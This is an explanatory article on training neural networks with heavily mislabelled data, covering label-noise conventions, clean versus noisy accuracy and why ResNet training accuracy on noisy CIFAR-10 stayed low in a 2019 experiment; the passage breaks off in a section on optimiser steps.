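# Is High Training Accuracy Necessary for Generalisation? Learning from Heavily Mislabelled Data

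## What do training accuracy, label noise and generalisation mean here?

In supervised classification, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes from examples that each come with an answer, called a label. CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset, contains small colour photographs in ten equally common classes (cat, truck, ship and so on), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A neural network computes a probability for each class from a picture's pixels, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability.

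Training means going through the examples many times and adjusting the network's weights a little at each step to reduce its error on them. The usual error measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the given label. Cross-entropy is used instead of the number of mistakes because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so it can't be used to decide how to adjust them.

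The training pictures already have labels, so a classifier is only useful for its predictions on other pictures. Generalisation means getting those predictions right. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) gives the usual reason for minimising training error, which is that one expects the error on new examples to be about the same. One might infer that a network with low training accuracy can't have learned much. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, questioned whether high training accuracy is necessary for learning and generalisation. Their networks had ended training with low accuracy on heavily mislabelled pictures, apparently without losing the patterns that also held on new ones. Whether high accuracy is necessary depends a good deal on which accuracy one means.

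### Three accuracies

Training accuracy is the share of training examples for which the network's prediction matches the given label, whether or not that label is correct. If a picture of a cat is labelled "ship", the prediction "cat" counts as a mistake. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unseen examples, scored against their true labels, which is what a user of the classifier would care about. Noisy test accuracy is accuracy on unseen examples, scored against labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels.

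Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, write these out formally. With h(x) for the prediction on input x, y for the true label and ỹ for the possibly wrong one, they come to:

- training accuracy = the fraction of the m training examples with h(xᵢ) = ỹᵢ
- clean accuracy = Pr[h(X) = Y]
- noisy test accuracy = Pr[h(X) = Ỹ]

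Training accuracy is measured on the finite set of examples the network was trained on. The other two are probabilities over fresh examples, which experimenters estimate on a test set.

Papers use "test accuracy" for both clean and noisy test accuracy, sometimes within one paper. Chen and colleagues (2019) first define it as agreement with the observed, partly wrong labels of a held-out half of the data, but later report it on a clean test set. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) measure it against true labels throughout *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. It matters which measure a paper reports, because with 80 percent of labels wrong, a flawless classifier gets 20 percent on the noisy measure and 100 percent on the clean one.

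"Generalisation" is similarly ambiguous. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) defines "generalization error" as the difference between training error and test error. When the test labels carry the same noise as the training labels, that difference is the generalisation gap. Clean accuracy is the measure of whether a network has learned to recognise anything, and it can be low even when the gap is small. For example, a program that outputs "cat" for every picture has a gap of roughly zero and a clean accuracy of 10 percent.

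### Symmetric noise and its two conventions

Real datasets contain wrong labels introduced by crowdsourcing and automatic web searches. Nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong, so researchers who want to control the label noise start with a clean dataset and corrupt it on purpose. Before training begins, they decide at random whether to change each picture's label, and to what. They do this only once, so a picture given a wrong label keeps it throughout training.

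A transition matrix T describes the procedure. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i carries label j, so each row adds up to 1. Using a single matrix for the whole dataset presupposes that the noise depends only on the class, so that a blurry cat is no likelier to become a "dog" than a sharp one. For symmetric noise with c classes and noise rate ε, the matrix is

T_ii = 1 − ε, and T_ij = ε/(c − 1) for every j other than i.

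With ten classes and ε = 0.8, symmetric noise puts 0.2 on the diagonal of the transition matrix and about 0.089 everywhere else. Four in five labels are wrong, but "cat" is still the most common label among cats, more than twice as common as any other. This is only true because the wrong labels are spread across the other nine classes. Asymmetric noise instead assigns them to one similar class, such as "automobile" for trucks. If more than half of the trucks are mislabelled this way, "automobile" becomes their most common label. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes symmetric noise as unlikely to match real labelling errors, though it is the main baseline for experiments.

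The matrix above follows the convention in which a corrupted label comes from the wrong classes only. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, use it, as do Chen and colleagues in 2019 and, more recently, *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026). Under the other convention the experimenter selects each example with probability p and gives it a label drawn from all c classes, the true one included. Zhang and colleagues did this, and so did *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023). One redrawn label in c comes out right by luck, so the share of labels that are really wrong is smaller than p. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, give the conversion:

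ε = p(c − 1)/c.

For ten classes, p = 0.8 means ε = 0.72. Two papers that both report "80 percent noise" on CIFAR-10 may therefore have trained on data with 20 and 28 percent correct labels, a large difference at this noise level. Labels become uninformative at p = 1.0 in the all-classes convention and at ε = 0.9 in the wrong-classes convention, because each of the ten labels is then equally likely whatever the picture shows. Above ε = 0.9, labels become informative again. At ε = 1.0 every label is wrong, so each one rules out a class.

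*Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) pointed out that earlier work had used both definitions, and later papers still confuse them. Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, write that the true label is among the flipping options, then give the matrix that excludes it. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, also describe a draw from all k classes, but set every entry of the matrix to η/(k − 1), where η is their noise rate. Each row then adds up to 1 only when η = (k − 1)/k, the rate at which the labels carry no information about the true class. It is safer to convert every figure to ε, the probability that a label is actually wrong.

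### From clean accuracy to noisy accuracy

Suppose a classifier has clean accuracy a, and somebody scores it on new pictures with symmetric noise in their labels. A prediction can match the noisy label in two ways. Either the prediction is right and the label survived, which has probability a(1 − ε), or the prediction is wrong and the noise happened to land on that same wrong class, which has probability (1 − a) × ε/(c − 1). Adding the two and collecting the terms in a gives

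noisy accuracy = a × [1 − cε/(c − 1)] + ε/(c − 1).

The bracket is the signal strength, λ. Since ε/(c − 1) equals (1 − λ)/c, the relation becomes

noisy accuracy = λ × clean accuracy + (1 − λ)/c.

The formula is easy to understand under the all-classes convention, where λ = 1 − p. A share λ of the labels is untouched, and on those the classifier scores its clean accuracy. The remaining labels are drawn at random, so any prediction matches its label with probability 1/c.

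With ten classes and ε = 0.8, λ = 1 − 8/9 = 1/9. A classifier that always predicts the true class scores 1/9 + 8/90 = 20 percent on the noisy labels. A uniform guesser scores 10 percent on both clean and noisy labels. The gap between them therefore shrinks from 90 percentage points on clean labels to 10 on noisy ones.

| Share of labels that are wrong (ε) | Share redrawn from all ten classes (p) | Signal strength (λ) | Noisy accuracy, always-right classifier | Noisy accuracy, uniform guesser |
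|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.0 | none | −0.11 | 0% | 10% |

Ghosh and colleagues proved the same linear relation for a family of error measures that includes the plain count of mistakes. The slope λ is positive when ε is below (c − 1)/c, so the classifier with the best noisy score also has the best clean score. The 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues extends this beyond symmetric noise to any transition matrix in which each diagonal entry is the largest in its row. If a classifier that is always right exists, its noisy accuracy of 1 − ε is the highest possible, and any classifier whose noisy accuracy approaches 1 − ε also approaches perfect clean accuracy.

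A shallow slope makes noisy scores hard to interpret, though. The same paper argues that a small noisy validation set is reliable because, with 1,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, the noisy accuracy is at most 4.8 points below the measured figure. At ε = 0.8, converting a difference in noisy accuracy to clean accuracy means multiplying it by nine, so 4.8 points become 43. The argument is therefore much stronger for mild noise than for the heavy noise discussed here.

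The derivation also assumes that, among pictures of the same true class, the classifier's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. This holds by construction for new pictures. It can fail on the training set, because the network learned from those wrong labels and may reproduce them.

A classifier that is always right matches all the correct training labels and none of the wrong ones. If each label is wrong with probability ε, its expected training accuracy is 1 − ε. For 50,000 pictures at ε = 0.8, that is 20 percent, and chance will hardly ever move it by more than half a percentage point. Low training accuracy is therefore compatible with perfect generalisation by definition. To score higher on the training set, a network would have to reproduce some of the wrong labels, such as "ship" for a picture of a cat.

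Memorisation is predicting the wrong label of a particular training example because the network saw that example with that label. Interpolation is fitting every training label, so that training accuracy reaches 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that standard networks can do this even when the labels are purely random. A training accuracy clearly above 1 − ε is a sign of memorisation, but one at or below 1 − ε doesn't rule it out. If 80 percent of the labels are wrong (ε = 0.8), and ignoring chance matches with wrong labels, a network could reach exactly 20 percent by getting 60 percent of the correctly labelled pictures right and memorising 10 percent of the rest.

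### Two things a network can learn from noisy labels

"Learning the correct distribution" can mean recovering the true label of each input. The standard for this is the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable true class for each input and so has the highest possible expected accuracy. It is always right unless some pictures are ambiguous, in which case it will sometimes be wrong and the ceilings in the table will be slightly lower.

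The phrase can also mean reproducing the noisy label probabilities for each input. For an unmistakable cat at ε = 0.8, those are 0.2 for "cat" and 0.089 for each of the other nine classes. Priebe and colleagues show that the noisy probability of a class is λ times its true probability plus (1 − λ)/c, which is the same straight line as before. When λ is positive, this flattens the probabilities without changing their order. A network that matches the noisy probabilities exactly therefore still gives the right class the highest probability, so it predicts the true label.

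The two targets need not conflict, but they do when the predictions themselves follow the noisy proportions, so that the network outputs "cat" for only 20 percent of new cat pictures and spreads the rest over the nine wrong classes. The network then behaves as a sampler, with a clean accuracy of 1 − ε, here 20 percent, where the Bayes classifier would have 100 percent. Nakkiran and Bansal draw the same contrast between a sampler from the label distribution and a Bayes-optimal classifier. The contrast matters for the 2019 question because Chen and colleagues used "generalization in distribution" in the sampler sense, meaning that the probability of predicting class j for a new example of class i equals T_ij. On that reading, a network at ε = 0.8 could generalise as claimed and still misclassify four out of five new pictures.

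The 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues gives a toy example in which both outcomes occur. There are eight possible inputs in two classes, and each label is wrong with probability one quarter. Given eight training labels, one per input, the classifier that maximises training accuracy copies all of them. Its accuracy is 100 percent on the training labels and 75 percent on the true labels, and its mistakes follow T. Given 32 labels, most inputs have several, and some of these conflict, so no classifier can match them all. The one with the highest training accuracy predicts the majority label for each input. Training accuracy then falls to 75 percent, and clean accuracy rises to 100 percent. Photographs in CIFAR-10 almost never repeat, so the data alone do not force a large network to take a majority vote.

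## What did the experiment that raised the question find?

Chen and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019. Most of it is about predicting how a network will behave after training on wrong labels and using those predictions to clean up datasets. They raise the question about training accuracy in one paragraph of the experiments. They had argued that a large enough network fits a noisy training set exactly, but under heavy noise their own networks fell far short of an exact fit.

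### The set-up

The researchers corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 at noise rates between 0 and 1, then randomly split the corrupted dataset into two halves, one for training and one for testing. Both halves therefore had the same kind of noise, and scoring predictions on the test half against its corrupted labels gave noisy test accuracy. By treating the original labels as the truth, they could also check how often the network classified pictures correctly.

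The network was ResNet-110, an image classifier with 110 layers. Chen and colleagues chose it to show the worst case, in which a network has enough capacity to memorise every corrupted label. For their other CIFAR-10 experiments, they used the smaller ResNet-32 because it trains faster.

The network trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training half) using Adam, a standard method for adjusting the weights. The learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments, started at 10⁻³ and fell in four steps to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Two common techniques made memorisation harder. Weight decay, set to 10⁻⁴, adds a small penalty on large weights, and data augmentation alters the pictures at random during training. Each time a picture came up, the program might flip it left to right, then added a four-pixel border and cut out a random window of the original size. This gives 162 possible versions of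 each picture, so the network saw any given version about once over the 200 epochs.

At noise rates of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, training accuracy ended at 58, 40, 24 and 36 percent.

### What they claimed about new pictures

Chen and colleagues' theory rests on Claim 1, their formal version of "generalization in distribution". The claim is that if the pictures are drawn independently from one distribution and the network has high enough capacity, its predictions on unseen data follow T. This means that M = T, where M is the confusion matrix and its entry M_ij is the share of test pictures of class i that the network assigns to class j.

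They supported it with experiments but gave no proof. It might be true because a network that has fitted every training label could treat a new picture like the training picture it most resembles. A new picture of a cat would then get the label of a training picture of a cat, and at ε = 0.8 four out of five of those labels are wrong.

Noisy test accuracy follows from Claim 1 in a few lines. Take a test picture of true class i. The network predicts j with probability T_ij, and the noise independently gave the picture the label j with probability T_ij as well. They agree on j with probability T_ij², and adding up over all classes gives

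noisy test accuracy for class i = Σⱼ T_ij².

Under symmetric noise, one term of the sum is (1 − ε)² and the other c − 1 terms are each (ε/(c − 1))², so

noisy test accuracy = (1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1).

Putting a clean accuracy of 1 − ε into the straight-line relation between clean and noisy accuracy gives the same expression. The expression is quadratic because noise lowers the score by corrupting both the network's predictions and the labels used to score them.

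For ten classes, the curve falls from 100 percent at ε = 0 to a minimum of 10 percent at ε = 0.9, then rises to 11.1 percent at ε = 1.0. It is so flat near the minimum that the formula also gives 11.1 percent at ε = 0.8, about one point above a uniform guesser. Under heavy noise, a good match between the formula and measured noisy accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that a network has learned anything. It does rule out a network that always predicts the true class, which would score 20 percent at ε = 0.8.

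Chen and colleagues added that their formula perfectly fits a curve that Zhang and colleagues had published earlier. But Zhang and colleagues redrew labels from all ten classes, so their noise level means something different, and Chen and colleagues did not mention converting it. Putting the unconverted level into the formula gives a result up to about five percentage points too low.

### What the confusion matrices show

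The confusion matrices are better evidence because they compare the predictions with the true classes. Chen and colleagues reported them for all four heavy noise rates. The diagonal entries are the clean accuracies for the ten classes, and if Claim 1 holds, each must equal 1 − ε.

| Noise rate (ε) | Clean accuracy under Claim 1 | Measured, average of ten classes | Measured, lowest and highest class |
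|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% | 29.7% | 22% and 40% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 19.7% | 15% and 25% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9.8% | 6% and 11% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 3.3% | 2% and 5% |

The networks' clean accuracy was only about 1 − ε. At ε = 0.8, the network classified one in five new pictures correctly, which is twice as good as guessing but too inaccurate to be useful.

Chen and colleagues plotted what they call label recall, the share of correctly labelled test pictures for which the network predicts that label. Because the mislabelled pictures are chosen at random, the correctly labelled ones are a fair sample of all pictures. Label recall is therefore an estimate of clean accuracy, which they never plotted under that name. They found it close to 1 − ε across the noise range, and slightly lower at some points. They attributed the shortfall to the mistakes a network makes on new pictures even without label noise.

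The network had still learned something about the classes. At ε = 0.8, its most common prediction for every class was the right one. For pictures of cats, it predicted "cat" 18 percent of the time and "dog", the next most common prediction, 13 percent. Pooling its predictions over a few hundred cat pictures would give the right answer, but its prediction for a single picture would probably be wrong.

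T describes the averages well but the details less well. Under T, every class should have a clean accuracy of 30 percent at ε = 0.7, but frogs had 40 and cats 22. Each wrong class should get about 8 percent of the predictions, but the network took cats for dogs 11 percent of the time and for ships only 6 percent. So the network still confused classes that look alike, despite the artificial noise. This confusion is clearer with asymmetric noise at a rate of 0.4, where each class has only one wrong label. The average clean accuracy was about 56 percent instead of 60, and the class used as the wrong label got 32 percent of the predictions instead of 40. The remaining 13 percent or so went to classes where T has zeros.

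At ε = 0.9, agreement with T means very little, because every entry of T is 0.1 and an untrained program that guesses uniformly would satisfy Claim 1 perfectly. The rows of the measured matrix are nearly identical, so the network's predictions hardly depended on the picture. It predicted "truck" somewhat more often than "bird" whatever the picture showed. Chen and colleagues counted this matrix as support for their claim, and formally it is, but the network hadn't learned anything that carries over to new pictures, because the training labels contained no information about the pictures.

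### How low were the training accuracies?

Chen and colleagues described the four training accuracies as "extremely low", which is true compared with 100 percent, but two other benchmarks are more informative. A classifier that always predicts the true label has an expected training accuracy of 1 − ε. A program that is given each picture's true class, but not its training label, and draws a label from T matches the training label with probability (1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1), by the same derivation as above.

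| Noise rate (ε) | Training accuracy | Always predicting the true label | Drawing labels from T | Estimated share of wrong labels memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58% | 30% | 14.4% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 11.1% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 10% | 10.0% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 36% | 0% | 11.1% | 28% |

All four training accuracies are well above both benchmarks, so calling them near chance would be an overstatement. The networks had memorised part of the noise. At ε = 0.8 the training accuracy was 40 percent, twice that of a perfect classifier, which is too high if the aim is to recognise what is in the pictures.

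The last column is a rough estimate, and Chen and colleagues did not make this calculation. It assumes that the network has memorised a share m of its training examples, regardless of whether their labels are right, and that it treats the rest like new pictures, drawing its predictions from T. With s for the accuracy of such draws, training accuracy is m + (1 − m)s, and solving for m gives

m = (training accuracy − s)/(1 − s).

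At ε = 0.8 this is (0.40 − 0.111)/(1 − 0.111), or about 0.33. The assumption about the remaining examples seems reasonable because the networks behaved this way on new pictures. If we instead assume that the network predicts the true label for everything it has not memorised, the estimates become 40, 25, 16 and 36 percent. The exact shares depend on the assumption, but no plausible assumption reduces them to zero.

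Some of this follows without any assumption about how the network works. At ε = 0.8 only about 20 percent of the training labels are correct, so if a network matches 40 percent of the labels, at least half of those matches must be to wrong labels. At ε = 0.9 the labels carry no information about the pictures, so the best expected accuracy without memorisation is 10 percent. The other 14 points can only come from the network having seen those particular examples with those labels.

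Training accuracy goes up again when every label is wrong, because each label still rules out one class. At a noise rate of ε = 1.0, the signal strength is −1/9, as far from zero as at ε = 0.8 but with the opposite sign. The network learned fairly well to avoid the true class, which it gave to new pictures only 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

But this signal can't account for much of the rise in training accuracy from 24 to 36 percent. Someone who knows that a picture shows a cat and that its label is wrong still has nine labels to choose from, so they will guess the label correctly 11.1 percent of the time instead of 10. Most of the 12-point difference must come from more memorisation. Chen and colleagues didn't explain why memorisation increased.

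### The augmentation explanation, and what the accuracy was measured on

Chen and colleagues attributed the low training accuracies to data augmentation. Under heavy noise, similar pictures of the same class often have different labels. A network that fits them all has to divide the space of images into many small regions, and a random crop or flip can easily move a picture out of its region. This explanation was a conjecture, since they reported no comparison run without augmentation.

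The paper doesn't specify whether it measures training accuracy on the altered pictures or the originals. The explanation suggests the altered ones, because a picture would land outside its region when altered. The instructions for the released code, *noisy label understanding utilizing*, don't specify this either, but they show that the authors used Keras, a software library for neural networks. By default, Keras computes training accuracy as a running average over the training batches, which here would be batches of altered pictures. The published figures are therefore probably accuracies on altered pictures. If so, accuracy on the originals may well have been higher, and the shares in the last column of the table would underestimate how many originals the networks had memorised.

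Chen and colleagues also gave no number of runs and no spread for the four training accuracies, though they reported averages over five runs for their data-cleaning experiments. The commands in the code's instructions run this experiment for one noise rate at a time. If each figure comes from a single run, a difference such as that between 24 and 36 percent could be partly due to chance. The gaps between the four figures and the benchmarks are all at least 14 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

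Chen and colleagues wrote that training accuracy converges to a low value, but the word "converges" is also open to some doubt. For the last 40 epochs the learning rate was a thousandth of its starting value or less, so the network could hardly change. Training accuracy would have levelled off under this schedule even if the network could have gone on memorising with a higher learning rate.

### The question

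After reporting the four figures, Chen and colleagues asked, "Is a high training accuracy a necessary condition of learning and generalization?" They answered that a sufficiently rich network, trained for long enough, can fit the training set and generalise in distribution even when its training accuracy is low. They called for more theory to explain this.

The first half of that answer is hard to reconcile with a training accuracy of 40 percent, since a network that scores so low has not fitted its training set in any ordinary sense. The second half has better support. At ε = 0.8, the network's predictions on new pictures followed T closely, though it was far from fully interpolating its training data. This is a counterexample to the idea that a network must fit all its labels before it can reproduce their distribution. But the network is a poor example of classifying well despite low training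 accuracy, because it was wrong on 80 percent of new pictures.

In their 2020 follow-up, Chen and colleagues distinguished three cases by the number of training examples. In the first, there are too few to learn anything general. In the third, there are so many that the best classifier on the noisy labels is also nearly perfect on the true ones. They placed the 2019 result in the middle case, which they described as having training accuracy close to 100 percent and M ≈ T. The heavy-noise networks of 2019 don't fit that description, because they had M ≈ T without training accuracy close to 100 percent.

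The 2019 paper also contains evidence that clean accuracy can exceed 1 − ε with such labels. Chen and colleagues used their formula to build a data-cleaning method. It trains a network on one half of the data, keeps the examples in the other half whose labels match the network's predictions, then swaps the halves and repeats. With this method, a ResNet-32 reached an average clean accuracy of 52 percent at ε = 0.8. Even in the first round, before any wrong labels had been removed, a ResNet-32 trained for only 50 epochs had a higher label recall than the 1 − ε of Claim 1. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the simpler network overfitting less.

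## Why does training accuracy stay low when most labels are wrong?

A training accuracy of 40 percent at ε = 0.8 is surprisingly low, because large networks usually fit wrong labels almost completely. Zhang and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, which makes ε = 0.9 and means the labels carry no information about the pictures. Without augmentation or weight decay, the five networks they tried reached 99.3 to 100 percent training accuracy and about 10 percent test accuracy. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the Inception network matched 95.2 percent of the random labels. The researchers hadn't tuned any settings for random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels.

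*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. If networks could represent only simple rules, their accuracy on random labels would be about as low in training as in testing. The older theory would therefore have predicted low training accuracy, and the 2019 result is the one that now needs a special explanation.

### The true class comes first

Networks tend to learn the true class of a mislabelled picture before they learn its wrong label. For a single example, cross-entropy pushes the score of the given label up by 1 − p and the score of every other class down by p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. At ε = 0.8, a training set of 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures has about 2,500 cats, of which roughly 500 are labelled "cat" and 222 carry each of the nine wrong labels. While the network gives all cats the same probabilities, these pushes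 balance when "cat" has a probability of 0.2 and every other class 0.089. The network then predicts "cat" for all 2,500, which matches the labels of only about 500, so its training accuracy is about 1 − ε.

To match a cat's wrong label, the network has to distinguish that cat from the others. Only one example pushes it to do so, while hundreds push it towards "cat", so memorising the wrong label usually takes longer than learning to recognise cats.

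Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured both stages. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without the image-specific layers of a ResNet, with 669,706 parameters on the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in MNIST. They used Adam for 200 epochs with no augmentation, dropout or weight decay. The figures are averages over ten runs per noise rate.

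| Noise rate (ε) | Mislabelled examples given their true class, epoch 5 | Training accuracy, epoch 5 | Training accuracy, epoch 200 | Wrong labels memorised, epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96.3% | 79.0% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| 0.4 | 95.7% | 59.1% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| 0.6 | 93.8% | 39.3% | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| 0.8 | 82.8% | 20.0% | 96.3% | 96.2% |

At epoch 5, training accuracy was low because the network mostly predicted the true labels, while most of the training labels were wrong. At ε = 0.8, clean accuracy peaked at 86.3 percent around epoch 3. By epoch 200, training accuracy had risen from 20 to 96 percent, and clean accuracy had fallen to 20 percent.

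The network memorised wrong labels gradually, beginning around epochs 10 to 12 and reaching the halfway point around epochs 18 to 23. At ε = 0.8, the share of mislabelled examples for which it predicted neither the true class nor the given label peaked at 36 percent around epoch 16.

Counting how many mislabelled training examples the network assigns to their true class is therefore a direct test for early learning. The losses are another indication. At ε = 0.8, when one mislabelled and one correctly labelled example were chosen at random, the mislabelled one had the higher average loss over the first ten epochs 97.7 percent of the time. When the loss was averaged over the first 50 epochs, this fell to 72.2 percent, because by then the network was fitting many of the wrong labels.

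The early stage doesn't last because memorising the labels reduces the training loss much further than learning the classes does. With ten classes, uniform guessing gives a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. A network that has learned the classes and assigns the noisy probabilities at ε = 0.8 lowers this only to 2.26, while memorising every label would lower it to zero. About 98 percent of the possible reduction therefore comes from memorisation, and further training will favour it unless something prevents it.

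Early learning alone can't explain the 2019 networks' final accuracy. At ε = 0.8, their training accuracy was twice 1 − ε, and they misclassified four in five new pictures. They had left the early stage, but something kept them from completing the next one.

### When no label is correct

Baygorrea and Gomes also trained on labels that were all wrong (ε = 1.0). Clean accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, far below the 10 percent expected from uniform guessing. A network must have learned something about the true class to predict it so rarely.

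Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure, the predictions on new images carried 4.0 percent of the information needed to identify the true class. The wrong labels carry about 4.6 percent, because each one rules out one of the ten classes. When labels were redrawn uniformly from all ten classes, clean accuracy was 10.1 percent and the predictions carried close to zero information about the true class.

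Baygorrea and Gomes found that the uniformly redrawn labels were also harder to fit. After 200 epochs, the network had memorised 86 percent of the wrong labels when all labels were redrawn (ε = 0.9), compared with 96 percent when every label was wrong (ε = 1.0). Memorisation was also higher at ε = 0.8 than at 0.9.

The 2019 training accuracies at these three rates, 40, 24 and 36 percent, show the same dip. Each figure might have come from a single run, so the rise from 24 to 36 percent could have been chance, but it recurred over ten runs on another dataset, which suggests that it was real. Labels with a little information about the class seem easier to memorise than labels with none, although neither study establishes why.

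### Contradictory copies

Sometimes high training accuracy is impossible for any network. If the same picture appears several times with different labels, a network that gives identical inputs identical outputs can match only one of those labels. With ten classes and random labels, the best possible training accuracy averages 55 percent when each picture has two labels and 43 percent when it has three.

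Suppose a dataset contains each picture 101 times, once with its correct label and 100 times with a label drawn at random from all ten classes. A model that always predicts the true class matches the correct label and, on average, ten of the 100 random labels, so its expected training accuracy is 11/101, or about 10.9 percent.

The ceiling is higher, because in 100 random draws some class will come up more than ten times by luck. Each class's count has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the largest of the ten counts averages about 15.1. Adding the correct label increases the largest count for roughly one picture in eight, which brings the average to about 15.25. The ceiling is then

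15.25/101 ≈ 15.1 percent.

A network that reached this ceiling would be a bad classifier. The true class is the most common label for only about 15 percent of the pictures, so for most of them the network would have to predict whichever wrong class happened to be the most common label. A classifier that always predicts the true class scores four percentage points lower on the training set.

One can check whether identical examples with conflicting labels keep training accuracy low by searching the dataset for duplicates and computing the highest training accuracy their labels allow. CIFAR-10 has very few duplicates, so this limit was close to 100 percent in the 2019 experiment.

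### Seeing each example once

Training accuracy must also stay low if the network sees each example only once and the program scores the prediction before updating the weights, because the network can't have memorised a label it hasn't seen. Training accuracy is then equivalent to noisy test accuracy. At ε = 0.8 with ten classes, it would be 14.4 percent for a network with a clean accuracy of 50 percent, and only 20 percent even for a perfect one.

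Even in a single pass, the network might remember an example after the update. One could check this by scoring the same examples again at the end of training. If accuracy on them is clearly above 1 − ε, the network has memorised some of the wrong labels.

The 2019 networks went through the training half 200 times, so they had many chances to memorise each label. But augmentation could turn each picture into any of 162 versions, so they rarely saw exactly the same pixels twice. If the network had treated different crops of one picture as different pictures, its training accuracy could not have exceeded about 20 percent at ε = 0.8 or 10 percent at ε = 0.9. It actually reached 40 and 24 percent, so what the network learned from one version of a picture carried over at least partly to others.

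### Augmentation

Chen and colleagues' own explanation was that augmentation keeps moving pictures out of the small regions that memorisation requires.

An observation by Zhang and colleagues supports part of this. Their network began to fit random labels sooner when they replaced the photographs with random pixels. They suggested that this was because random images are further apart than photographs of the same kind of thing, which makes it easier for the network to learn an arbitrary label for each one. Shifting the photographs about should make arbitrary labels even harder to learn.

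But augmentation doesn't generally prevent memorisation. Zhang and colleagues reported that explicit regularisation, which they define to include data augmentation, didn't qualitatively change the ability to fit random labels. In further runs, Inception still fitted nearly all random CIFAR-10 labels, both with random crops and with fuller augmentation. This is the most important evidence against Chen and colleagues' explanation, because random labels at ε = 0.9 are as uninformative as labels can be.

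In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) used augmentation closer to the 2019 augmentation. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the same kind of random flips and crops, at noise rates of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with three runs at each. Training accuracy on the given labels approached 100 percent at every rate after only 100 epochs.

Their highest noise rate was below all four for which Chen and colleagues gave training accuracies. A ResNet-18 also has several times as many weights as a ResNet-110, despite having fewer layers. So these runs don't rule out a large effect of augmentation on the ResNet-110 at ε = 0.8. They do show that augmentation alone doesn't keep training accuracy low when more than half the labels are wrong.

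The 2019 figures probably refer to altered pictures, but a jump from 40 percent accuracy on those to nearly 100 percent on the originals would be surprising. The original is one of the 162 versions of each picture, the unflipped crop from the exact centre. The network might do better on it because the other crops cut off part of the picture, but it saw the original no more often than the other versions.

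### Weight decay, dropout and capacity

Weight decay penalises large weights, so it could stop a network from memorising individual pictures, but its effect depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues found that, with weight decay turned on, Inception and their perceptrons still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels, but AlexNet, an older image classifier, failed to converge.

Weight decay is unlikely to be the main cause. The 2019 setting of 10⁻⁴ was mild, and Bathula and Joshi still got close to 100 percent training accuracy with five times as much. Baygorrea and Gomes tried 10⁻⁴ with Adam, the combination used in 2019, and the final clean accuracy was on average 39.5 points below its peak, compared with 40.3 points without weight decay. The perceptron had evidently memorised nearly as much with weight decay as without it. Weight decay can have a much larger effect elsewhere, for example in networks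 trained on modular arithmetic.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which makes it harder for the network to rely on a few units to recognise one picture. Using both dropout and weight decay on ImageNet lowered Inception's accuracy on random labels from 95.2 percent to about 90 percent. Chen and colleagues don't list dropout among their settings, so it probably didn't affect their result.

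A network could also be too small to store all the labels, but this seems unlikely for a ResNet-110. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n inputs with d numbers each. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so 25,000 pictures would take about 53,000 weights, far fewer than a ResNet-110 has. If the network had to fit each of the 162 versions of every picture separately, n would be about 4 million and the formula would give 8.1 million weights, which is more than a ResNet-110 has. But the formula gives a sufficient number of weights, not the minimum, and the network doesn't have to fit the versions separately because all versions of a picture share one label.

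Chen and colleagues cited this theorem as showing that networks can always reach zero training error without augmentation. It shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The experiments are more useful. The MNIST perceptron had fewer weights than a ResNet-110 and more than twice as many labels to memorise, yet it memorised 96 percent of the wrong ones at ε = 0.8. If capacity were the obstacle in 2019, a wider network trained in the same way would reach higher training accuracy.

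### The optimiser and the number of steps

Training accuracy can also stay low because the run ends before the network has finished memorising the wrong labels. This is more likely with heavier noise because memorising takes longer. Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptron needed about 44 epochs to memorise 90 percent of the wrong labels at ε = 0.2, and 72 at ε = 0.8.

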